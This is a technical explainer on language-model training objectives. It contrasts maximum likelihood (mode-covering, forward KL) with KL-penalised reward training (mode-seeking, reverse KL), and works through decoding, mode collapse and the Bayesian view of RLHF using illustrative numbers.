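# Training objectives for dialogue assistants and for language models: mode-covering and mode-seeking

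## The two training objectives and the terms they need

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers use two training objectives to turn one into a dialogue assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Under the first, maximum likelihood, they adjust the network to give high probability to the text in a very large collection. Under the second, they adjust it so that its replies earn a high reward, a number that represents how good a reply is. Researchers often describe the difference with terms from statistics. They call maximum likelihood "mode-covering", meaning that it spreads probability over everything in the data, and reward training "mode-seeking", meaning that it concentrates probability on the peaks and neglects the rest. This description is partly right, but we need exact definitions to identify which part.

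Nathan Lambert shows the practical difference in *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training (all training after the first, general phase). He gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is a base model, meaning a language model trained on general text but not as an assistant. It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida that year and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, gives one full sentence naming Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

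Both outputs contain the right name, but the base model's is a plausible passage from a document, perhaps a list of office-holders, while Tülu's is an answer. Lambert adds that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the data mix, so the contrast may be weaker in newer ones.

### From next tokens to whole texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.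 The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

The same multiplication works for a text $x$ of any length $T$:

$$\pi_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. No approximation is involved, since any distribution over sequences factorises this way. A machine for predicting the next token is thus also a distribution over whole documents and whole replies. Logarithms (natural ones throughout) turn the product into a sum, and maximum likelihood training makes that sum as large as possible on average:

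$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the training text. At every position the training program compares the model's prediction with the one token that really came next. Practitioners also call this minimising cross-entropy. Lambert puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Nothing in the formula refers to whether a text is true or useful. A kind of text counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

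Suppose a user writes "My laptop will not switch on", and a base model divides its probability among five kinds of reply. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Reply | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|
| A checklist of steps | 0.10 |
| A clarifying question | 0.05 |
| Wrong advice | 0.15 |
| A sarcastic remark | 0.30 |
| "Same problem here" | 0.40 |

If people in the training text respond to such messages in these proportions, the model's predictions are perfect by the standard of maximum likelihood. But only the first two replies would help the laptop's owner, and their combined probability is 0.15. The most likely reply is not one of them.

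*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes this kind of mismatch. It calls the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The criticism is about what the model predicts, so it can apply even to a model that predicts very well.

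A user can avoid some of this without training the model, because the probabilities depend on the preceding text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that "Charles" becomes a very likely next token when a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* is followed by "A:". Chen and Arora (2024), in *Lecture 9* of a Princeton course on language models, list a suitable prompt as the simplest alignment method. The laptop message has no such prompt around it, and most people who use an assistant do not want to write one.

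### Policies, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains models by scoring their attempts, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, a language model's policy is a probability distribution over possible completions, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the reply. So the policy is the language model, and each next token is an action.

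The reward $r(x, y)$ is usually one number for the whole reply, and it is given only when the reply is finished. Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs* that reward training therefore lacks the correct next token that pretraining had at every position, and how good a token is may depend on everything after it. The training program therefore samples complete replies from the model, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that scored well.

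For some tasks, a program can score the replies. For a request like the laptop one, nobody knows how to write "helpful" as a formula, but people can tell a better reply from a worse one. So developers show raters two replies to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The preferred reply explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other trails off by saying it is basically just physics.

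From many such choices developers fit a reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which is maximum likelihood again, applied to choices between texts. Only differences in score matter, so adding 10 points to every reply to a prompt would change no prediction. Chen and Arora note that chess ratings use the same formula, with wins and losses in place of preferences. On the chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds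 of ten to one.

Raters who compare the checklist with "same problem here" will nearly always pick the checklist. The base model produces the other reply four times as often, but this doesn't affect their choice, so reward training is not tied to the frequencies in the data. It also introduces a new source of error, because a rater who knows little about laptops may well prefer confident wrong advice to a clarifying question.

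In a modern recipe, pretraining applies maximum likelihood to general text and produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies maximum likelihood to chosen example replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on its own sampled replies, using scores from a reward model built on human comparisons. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the examples of checking the final result of a mathematics problem and running the tests on a piece of code.

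In its standard form, the objective for the reward stage is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a saved earlier copy, usually the model as SFT left it. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets its weight. (Many RLVR recipes now leave the penalty out, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports.) The exact optimum is the reference model itself, re-weighted towards replies with high reward.

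The most important difference between the two objectives is the distribution each expectation is taken over. Maximum likelihood averages over human-written text from $p_{\text{data}}$, while reward training averages over replies sampled from $\pi_\theta$, the model being trained. A good reply that the model never samples therefore receives no score.

### KL divergence in two directions

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes,

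$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, so swapping the distributions generally changes its value. Let $p$ be a target distribution, meaning the exact optimum of some training objective, and let $q$ be the model. The forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, is an average over samples from the target, and the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, is an average over samples from the model.

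In this example, the target assigns probabilities (0.495, 0.01, 0.495) to three outcomes, giving it two peaks with a gap between them, and only two models are available.

| Candidate model | Probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One peak | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Lower divergence is better, so training by forward KL would produce the spread model and training by reverse KL would produce the single peak. The results differ only because neither candidate matches the target. A model equal to the target would have zero divergence in both directions, so it would be the best choice under both objectives. The imperfect candidate (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) would also be the best of the three under both, since its forward KL of 0.07 and reverse KL of 0.14 are lower than those of the other two.

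The individual terms show where the large values come from. In the forward KL of the one-peak model, the third outcome alone contributes 0.495 × log(0.495/0.01), or 1.93, because the target produces that outcome about half the time and the model almost never does. In the reverse KL of the spread model, the middle outcome contributes 1.17, because the model gives it a third of its probability and the target almost never produces it. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for missing outcomes that are common under the target, while reverse KL heavily penalizes it for producing outcomes that are rare under the target. The names "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" refer to these two penalties, a mode being a peak of the distribution.

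*TMPO* (2026), a paper on reward training for diffusion models, extends the same account to the limit where the model's probability for an outcome in the target falls to zero. The forward KL then grows without bound, while that outcome contributes exactly zero to the reverse KL. The paper therefore concludes that a policy under reverse KL can collapse onto a single mode without penalty, which is too strong. The model (1, 0, 0) has a reverse KL of log(1/0.495), about 0.70. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the probability it took from the third outcome moved to the first, and the excess there raises the reverse KL.

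By Pinsker's inequality, if either forward or reverse KL is below $\delta$, the model's probability for every outcome is within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of the target's. A reverse KL of 0.02, for example, means that no probability is off by more than 0.10, so the model cannot be missing a peak of 0.495. *TMPO* also uses this inequality, but presents it as a guarantee that reverse KL lacks. The two directions differ mainly when the model is far from its target.

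The textbook example of the split assumes that distance from the start. Chen and Arora fit a single bell curve to a target made of two. The best fit under forward KL is a wide curve over both humps, while the best fit under reverse KL is a narrow curve over one of them. A single bell curve cannot have two humps, however it is trained. A language model does not have this limit, because it can give high probability to both the checklist and the clarifying question.

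*Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) compares the two directions of the KL divergence for training diffusion and flow policies. It acknowledges that models this expressive may weaken both the mode-covering and mode-seeking tendencies, though the choice of direction may still affect performance in practice. Lambert similarly argues that the usual intuition assumes a policy with one peak, while language models' policies have many. Researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's narrowness comes from the direction of the KL divergence and how much comes from the target it is trained towards.

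## What maximum likelihood teaches a language model

A training objective sets both a target and a direction of divergence. For maximum likelihood, the target is the training text and the direction is forward KL, as a short rearrangement of the loss shows.

### From cross-entropy to forward KL

Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(x)$ over texts $x$ from $p_{\text{data}}$. If we add and subtract $\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log p_{\text{data}}(x)$, it splits into two parts:

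$$
\begin{aligned}
-\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log \pi_\theta(x)
&= -\sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log p_{\text{data}}(x) + \sum_x p_{\text{data}}(x)\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)} \\
&= H(p_{\text{data}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)
\end{aligned}
$$

The entropy $H(p_{\text{data}})$ measures how varied the training text is. It does not depend on $\theta$, so any fall in the loss during training is an equal fall in the forward KL. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals $p_{\text{data}}$.

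The five replies to the laptop message have an entropy of 1.39, so a base model that reproduces their proportions has a loss of 1.39 and a forward KL of zero. A model that the laptop's owner would much rather use gives 0.60 to the checklist, 0.30 to the clarifying question, 0.04 to wrong advice and 0.03 to each of the other two replies. Its loss is 3.05 and its forward KL is 1.66, so further training on the same data would turn it back into the base model.

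Like the loss, the forward KL can be written as a sum over tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that the sum has one divergence for each next-token prediction, weighted by how often its context occurs. Matching whole documents is therefore the same task as matching every next-token distribution, and errors after common openings count for more than errors after rare ones.

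### What missing text and bad text cost

The clarifying question makes up 0.05 of the data. If the model gives it a probability of one in a million, that reply alone adds 0.05 × log(0.05/0.000001), or 0.54, to the forward KL. Each further cut by a factor of a million adds another 0.69, without limit.

Maximum likelihood penalizes bad text only indirectly. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the model gives to bad text lowers the probability of good text, which raises the loss. If a model gives a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability to gibberish that never occurs in the data, and divides the rest in the right proportions, its loss rises by $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$. That is 0.03 for a share of 3 per cent and 0.69 for a share of one half. Aboulalaâ describes the penalty for probability outside the data as zero, which is right only in the sense that no term of the loss refers to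 such text.

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes an extreme case, a mixture that draws from a good model 1 per cent of the time and from noise the other 99 per cent. Compared with the good model alone, the mixture's loss on a real example is higher by at most log 100, or 4.61, however large the example is. The paper is about images, but the same arithmetic holds for text. If the good model has an average loss of 2 per token on a 1,000-token document, switching to the mixture raises the total loss from 2,000 to less than 2,005. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, and the usual measure of how well a language model predicts) rises from 7.39 to 7.42, although 99 samples in 100 are now noise. Conversely, a model that stores its training images and returns them produces excellent samples but has a very poor loss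 on new images.

Real language models rarely produce whole documents of noise. More often, they assign a little probability at each step to a long tail of unsuitable tokens. In an example from Aboulalaâ, the tail holds 3 per cent of the probability, which adds about 0.03 to the loss per token. At that rate, a reply of 500 tokens will almost certainly include at least one token from the tail, and the model must then continue from text that contains a mistake.

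### What the model gains and what it lacks

Maximum likelihood penalizes a model heavily for giving very low probability to text in the training data, but only lightly for giving some probability to bad text. A trained model therefore keeps some probability on nearly every kind of text that people write, including legal notices, jokes, error messages and insults, which is why maximum likelihood is called mode-covering.

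Forward KL alone doesn't explain how a language model can write something new. The distribution that minimizes it on a finite training collection is a copy of that collection, with zero probability for every other text. According to Aboulalaâ, a model doesn't become such a copy because it has to use the same parameters for every context. The network maps contexts with similar continuations to similar internal vectors, so an example in one context also changes the predictions in contexts that never occurred in training.

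Maximum likelihood also pushes next-token probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. Suppose one token follows a phrase 70 per cent of the time, and all other tokens count as a single alternative. A model that gives the token a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9. The loss is lowest when the probability matches the frequency in the data, and a loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

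The model is calibrated, though, on which token comes next. A model with perfect token frequencies will give a high probability to a false statement that people often repeat. Aboulalaâ cites a theorem of Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model, whatever its architecture, must produce false facts at a rate of at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text.

The loss also does not favour a helpful reply over a common one, as the laptop example showed. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) traces the problem to content in the training text such as insults, private information and popular falsehoods. Supervised fine-tuning changes the text but keeps the objective. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) shows that it still minimises forward KL, with the example replies as the target.

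### Sampling, sharpening and searching

A trained model supplies probabilities, and a separate program has to turn them into text. People often run together three ways of doing this.

Sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. By the chain rule, the finished text is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts.

Sharpening changes the token probabilities before sampling. Temperature $T$ replaces each probability $\pi(v)$ with a number proportional to $\pi(v)^{1/T}$, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of tokens, while nucleus (or top-p) truncation keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

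Searching involves no draw. A program looks for the single output with the highest probability, which is the mode of the model's distribution.

The laptop message shows how far apart the results can be. The table treats each reply as if it were one token.

| Reply | Sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checklist of steps | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| A clarifying question | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
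| Wrong advice | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.176 | 0 |
| A sarcastic remark | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0 |
| "Same problem here" | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 1 |

Sampling at temperature 0.5 reduces the share of helpful replies from 15 per cent to about 4 per cent, and nucleus truncation removes both helpful replies. Sharpening uses only the model's own probabilities, so it works well when the rare tokens are junk but badly when the good replies are rare.

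Current assistants mostly use sampling with mild sharpening. Aboulalaâ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set a default temperature of 1.0 in their APIs, and that DeepSeek documents a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus of 0.95. Several frontier models now reject any setting other than the default. However, these models have been through reward training, so they no longer sample from the distribution that maximum likelihood produced.

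Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable text, called the mode. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while token B has probability 0.4 and only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text of probability 0.06, although the text that starts with B has probability 0.4. Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partial texts, often ten or so, and extending them side by side, but it can also miss the mode.

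### Why the most probable output is a poor reply

For years researchers could not tell whether bad outputs came from the model or from an incomplete search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, answered this question for one machine translation model by finding its true modes. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so extending a partial translation can only lower its probability. Their program therefore abandons a branch as soon as its probability drops below that of the best complete translation found so far.

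They ran exact search on 2,169 English sentences to translate into German. For 51.8 per cent of them, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search, which kept ten partial translations at a time, missed the mode for 57.7 per cent of the sentences and scored 30.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. Exact search always found the mode but scored only 2.1, so the usable translations depended on beam search missing it.

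An empty output can be more probable than a good translation because it takes only one decision, to stop at once, while a longer output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model gives stopping at once a probability of 0.001. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a lower total probability, about 0.0008. Sampling from the same model would still return an empty translation only about once in a thousand tries.

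Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, which they believed had a built-in bias towards short translations. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode. They imagine training data in which a small share of the examples are each replaced by one of ten fixed bad outputs. If each source has 20 equally likely good translations, the mode is still good as long as the share of bad examples stays below one third. But a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. Because the probability is split among so many, a bad output becomes the mode once the share of bad examples exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$.

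This argument shows that a model can have a bad mode without any modelling error, but it does not show that the translation models were free of such error. A stronger system in Stahlberg and Byrne's comparison had empty modes for 25.8 per cent of the sentences, about half the weaker system's rate, which suggests that model quality also matters.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on larger models, using 1,000 instructions as prompts. For LLaMA-7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, the mode was empty for 70.7 per cent of the prompts. It was empty for 16 per cent with Alpaca and 7.7 per cent with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on example replies. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA's mode was not empty asked for a single fact. The empty modes came from open-ended requests, which are a large part of an assistant's work.

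Neural dialogue models had shown a related fault some years before. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on 20 million pairs of film subtitles and listed its most probable replies. For "what is your name?", the top reply was "I don't know.", with an average log-probability of −0.91 per token, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert." "I don't know." was also the top reply to "How old are you?" and "What are you doing?". Because the scores are averages per token, short replies had no automatic advantage. Li and colleagues point instead to the phrase's frequency. "I don't know" appears in 0.45 per cent of the training sentences, a high share for one phrase in such varied material. Probability is also divided in the way Yoshida and colleagues describe, because "My name is Robert." is one of many replies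 that differ only in the name, while "I don't know" fits nearly any question.

The trained model's distribution already contained better replies. Li and colleagues left that model unchanged and added a second one that predicts the message from the reply. "I don't know" is weak evidence of what the message was, so it ranks lower when both models score the replies. On a set of Twitter conversations, this raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and the share of distinct word pairs in the output from 0.107 to 0.270.

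In longer texts, the typical failure is repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared human text with 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens generated by OpenAI's GPT-2 Large. It counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity under the model | Repetitive passages |
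|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search repeats itself less often partly because its outputs are shorter. The loops sustain themselves because, for the vast majority of phrases tested, each repetition made the next one more probable. Plain sampling avoids these loops but produces text with nearly twice the perplexity of human writing, as we would expect if the tail of the model's distribution contains mistakes that training penalizes only lightly. Cutting off the tail brings the perplexity close to that of human writing.

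Human text is therefore far from the most probable text, even under the model's own distribution. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, and so would not bother to write a text in which every word is as predictable as possible.

All of these experiments used models that are now old, and the literature that followed includes no exact search on a current frontier model. The newer evidence is indirect. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still warns that choosing the most probable continuation often gives repetitive and overly predictable text, though it notes that greedy decoding remains in wide use. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, much of it long repeated phrases, in 6.8 per cent of generations. The rate was 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek's models and 10.3 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen.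 These results show that models still produce repetitive loops, but they don't establish what the most probable outputs are.

On a narrower task, Harada et al. (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested whether greedy decoding had missed a better answer. They gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini a puzzle about trains, and it assigned a higher log-probability to its own answer (−32.84) than to the optimal solution (−52.63). A more thorough search for likely answers would therefore not have helped here. They tested only one puzzle and one wording of the solution, so the gap of about 20 may partly reflect the wording.

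The findings have limits. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to the length of the human translation, on the part of the test set where this was feasible, it scored 37.9 against 37.0 for beam search. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable translations of a given length, up to 12 tokens, were nearly always fluent. Searching for the most probable text can even give better results than sampling. In another of their examples, every word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. The most probable story has no errors, whereas a sampled story has ten on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. A model can also have a dull mode without being dull overall. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) stresses that the learned distribution includes rare patterns as well as common ones, and attributes bland output in practice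 to low temperatures, alignment training and uniform prompts.

### Which mode an assistant should seek

When the most probable output was good, a constraint other than probability, such as a required length, had usually narrowed the choice first. Yoshida and colleagues extended this to LLaMA-7B by using a classifier to guide the search away from bad outputs, and obtained reasonable replies even though the model had not been trained to follow instructions.

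The same point applies to training a model that can give only one reply to the laptop message. Its forward KL from the data is infinite whichever reply it gives, because it misses the other four. Its reverse KL is minus the logarithm of the reply's probability in the data, which is 0.92 for "Same problem here" and 2.30 for the checklist. Switching from forward to reverse KL, with the training text still as the target, would therefore make this model always answer "Same problem here". An assistant should seek the mode of a different target distribution, one that peaks at the checklist, rather than that of the language model. The frequencies in $p_{\text{data}}$ do not contain the information needed to build that distribution.

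## What reward training with a KL penalty aims at

A reward supplies the information that frequencies lack. Suppose the checklist earns a reward of 1.0, the clarifying question 0.9, and the other three replies to the laptop message 0. The simplest objective is to maximise the expected reward with no penalty. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, this is

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$$

The sum is a weighted average of the rewards, so it reaches 1.0 only if the checklist has all of the probability. Each percentage point of probability on the clarifying question lowers the sum by 0.001. The question therefore has zero probability at the optimum, although it is nearly as good as the checklist.

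Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that better exploration would not prevent it, because the optimum is the same even if training samples every possible reply equally often. A reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent it either.

But if both good replies earned 1.0, every division of the probability between them would have the same expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that such ties are normal when a program marks answers right or wrong. A model that always gives the same correct answer then scores as well as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

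Training can still collapse in that situation. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a version of the 2022 paper written for the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), describes a case where any text containing the word "Paris" gets a reward of 1. Infinitely many sentences would get that reward, but the model converged on a narrow set of texts that repeat "Paris" as often as possible. A model with varied outputs would have scored as well, so the optimum alone does not explain the collapse.

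### Deriving the optimum

With the penalty, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which enforces the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

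$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every reply, $\log \pi(y)$ must equal $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating turns the constant into a normalising factor:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

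The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. A reply with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Adding a constant to every reward again makes no difference, because the constant cancels against $Z$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless the scale of the rewards is also known.

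Dymetman traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). Ziegler and colleagues adopted the objective for fine-tuning language models in 2019.

### Distance from the reference and distance from the target

Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. If we substitute this into $J(\pi)$, the reference model cancels out of the sums:

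$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Because $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the target distribution of this kind of training.

The two divergences are easy to confuse because the model comes first in both. The penalty is the model's divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where training starts, and the fit is its divergence from $\pi^*$, where training would end if it succeeded completely. The table compares three models at $\beta = 0.1$.

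| Model | Expected reward | KL from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Objective $J$ | KL from $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.145 | 0 | 0.145 | 6.42 |
| The optimum $\pi^*$ | 0.984 | 1.97 | 0.787 | 0 |
| Checklist only | 1.000 | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.17 |

The reference model has no penalty but is by far the worst fit. The model that always gives the checklist has the highest expected reward, but its penalty of 0.230 leaves it 0.017 below the optimum. This gap is 0.1 times the model's KL of 0.17 from $\pi^*$.

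Penalised reward training minimises a reverse KL, so the usual label, mode-seeking, is right in that sense. But the target $\pi^*$ can have as many peaks as the reward and the reference model allow. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward whose optimum is exactly a two-peaked mixture. The construction works for any distribution $p$ within the support of the reference model, because the reward $\beta \log(p(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ makes $\pi^*$ equal to $p$.

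An example is the earlier model that the laptop's owner would prefer, which gives the checklist a probability of 0.60 and the clarifying question 0.30. At $\beta = 0.1$, this model is the exact optimum if the reward is 0.18 for each of the two good replies, −0.13 for wrong advice, −0.23 for sarcasm and −0.26 for "Same problem here". Reverse KL does not stop a model from reaching this target if the model can represent it.

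### The laptop example at different penalty weights

With the original rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and the base model as the reference, the optimum depends heavily on $\beta$.

| Reply | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checklist of steps | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.99998 |
| A clarifying question | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.00002 |
| The other three together | 0.85 | 0.68 | under 0.001 | effectively 0 |

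At $\beta = 1$, the penalty is so strong that two-thirds of replies are still useless. At $\beta = 0.1$, the useless replies almost disappear and both good ones remain. At $\beta = 0.01$, the clarifying question disappears too.

The ratio between two replies shows why:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

The reference model produces the checklist twice as often as the question. The checklist's reward is 0.1 higher, which multiplies that ratio by 1.1 at $\beta = 1$, by 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

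If the rewards come from a Bradley–Terry reward model, a lead of 0.1 means that raters choose the checklist over the question only 52.5 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, this slight preference leads to a policy that gives the checklist about 44,000 times as often as the question. Rater data can hardly support such fine distinctions. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which raters agreed with one another on 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons.

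With equal rewards the exponential is 1, so the two good replies keep their ratio of 2:1 at every $\beta$. As $\beta$ falls, their probabilities approach 0.667 and 0.333. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the general rule that the optimum preserves the reference model's proportions within each level of reward. For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman calls the limit the filtered model, which is the reference model with all the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up.

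A sensible value of $\beta$ also depends on how good the reference model is. Dymetman calculates the $\beta$ at which 90 per cent of the target's answers are correct, when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is 0.23 if the reference model is right 10 per cent of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. For the laptop message, where 15 per cent of the reference model's replies are good, the same calculation gives 0.25. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the success rate they want and calculate $\beta$ from it.

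Repeated training strengthens the effect. If a developer uses the optimum as the new reference model and trains again with the same rewards, the exponents add. Ten rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same distribution as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every reply the reference model can produce, and concludes that a model with a KL penalty cannot collapse. The proof is sound, but the conclusion is too strong, because at $\beta = 0.01$ a user would see the clarifying question only about once in 44,000 replies.

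### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule updates beliefs on evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true) and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. In the formula for $\pi^*$, the reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

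Korbak and colleagues make this precise for rewards that are never positive. They introduce an event $O$, which stands for optimality, and give it the probability $e^{r(y)}$ when the reply is $y$. At $\beta = 1$, the posterior distribution over replies given $O$ is then $\pi^*$, and

$$\log P(O) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is the penalised objective, which is less than the left-hand side by exactly $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Reward training with a KL penalty is a case of variational inference, a method statisticians often use to approximate a posterior by raising a lower bound of this kind.

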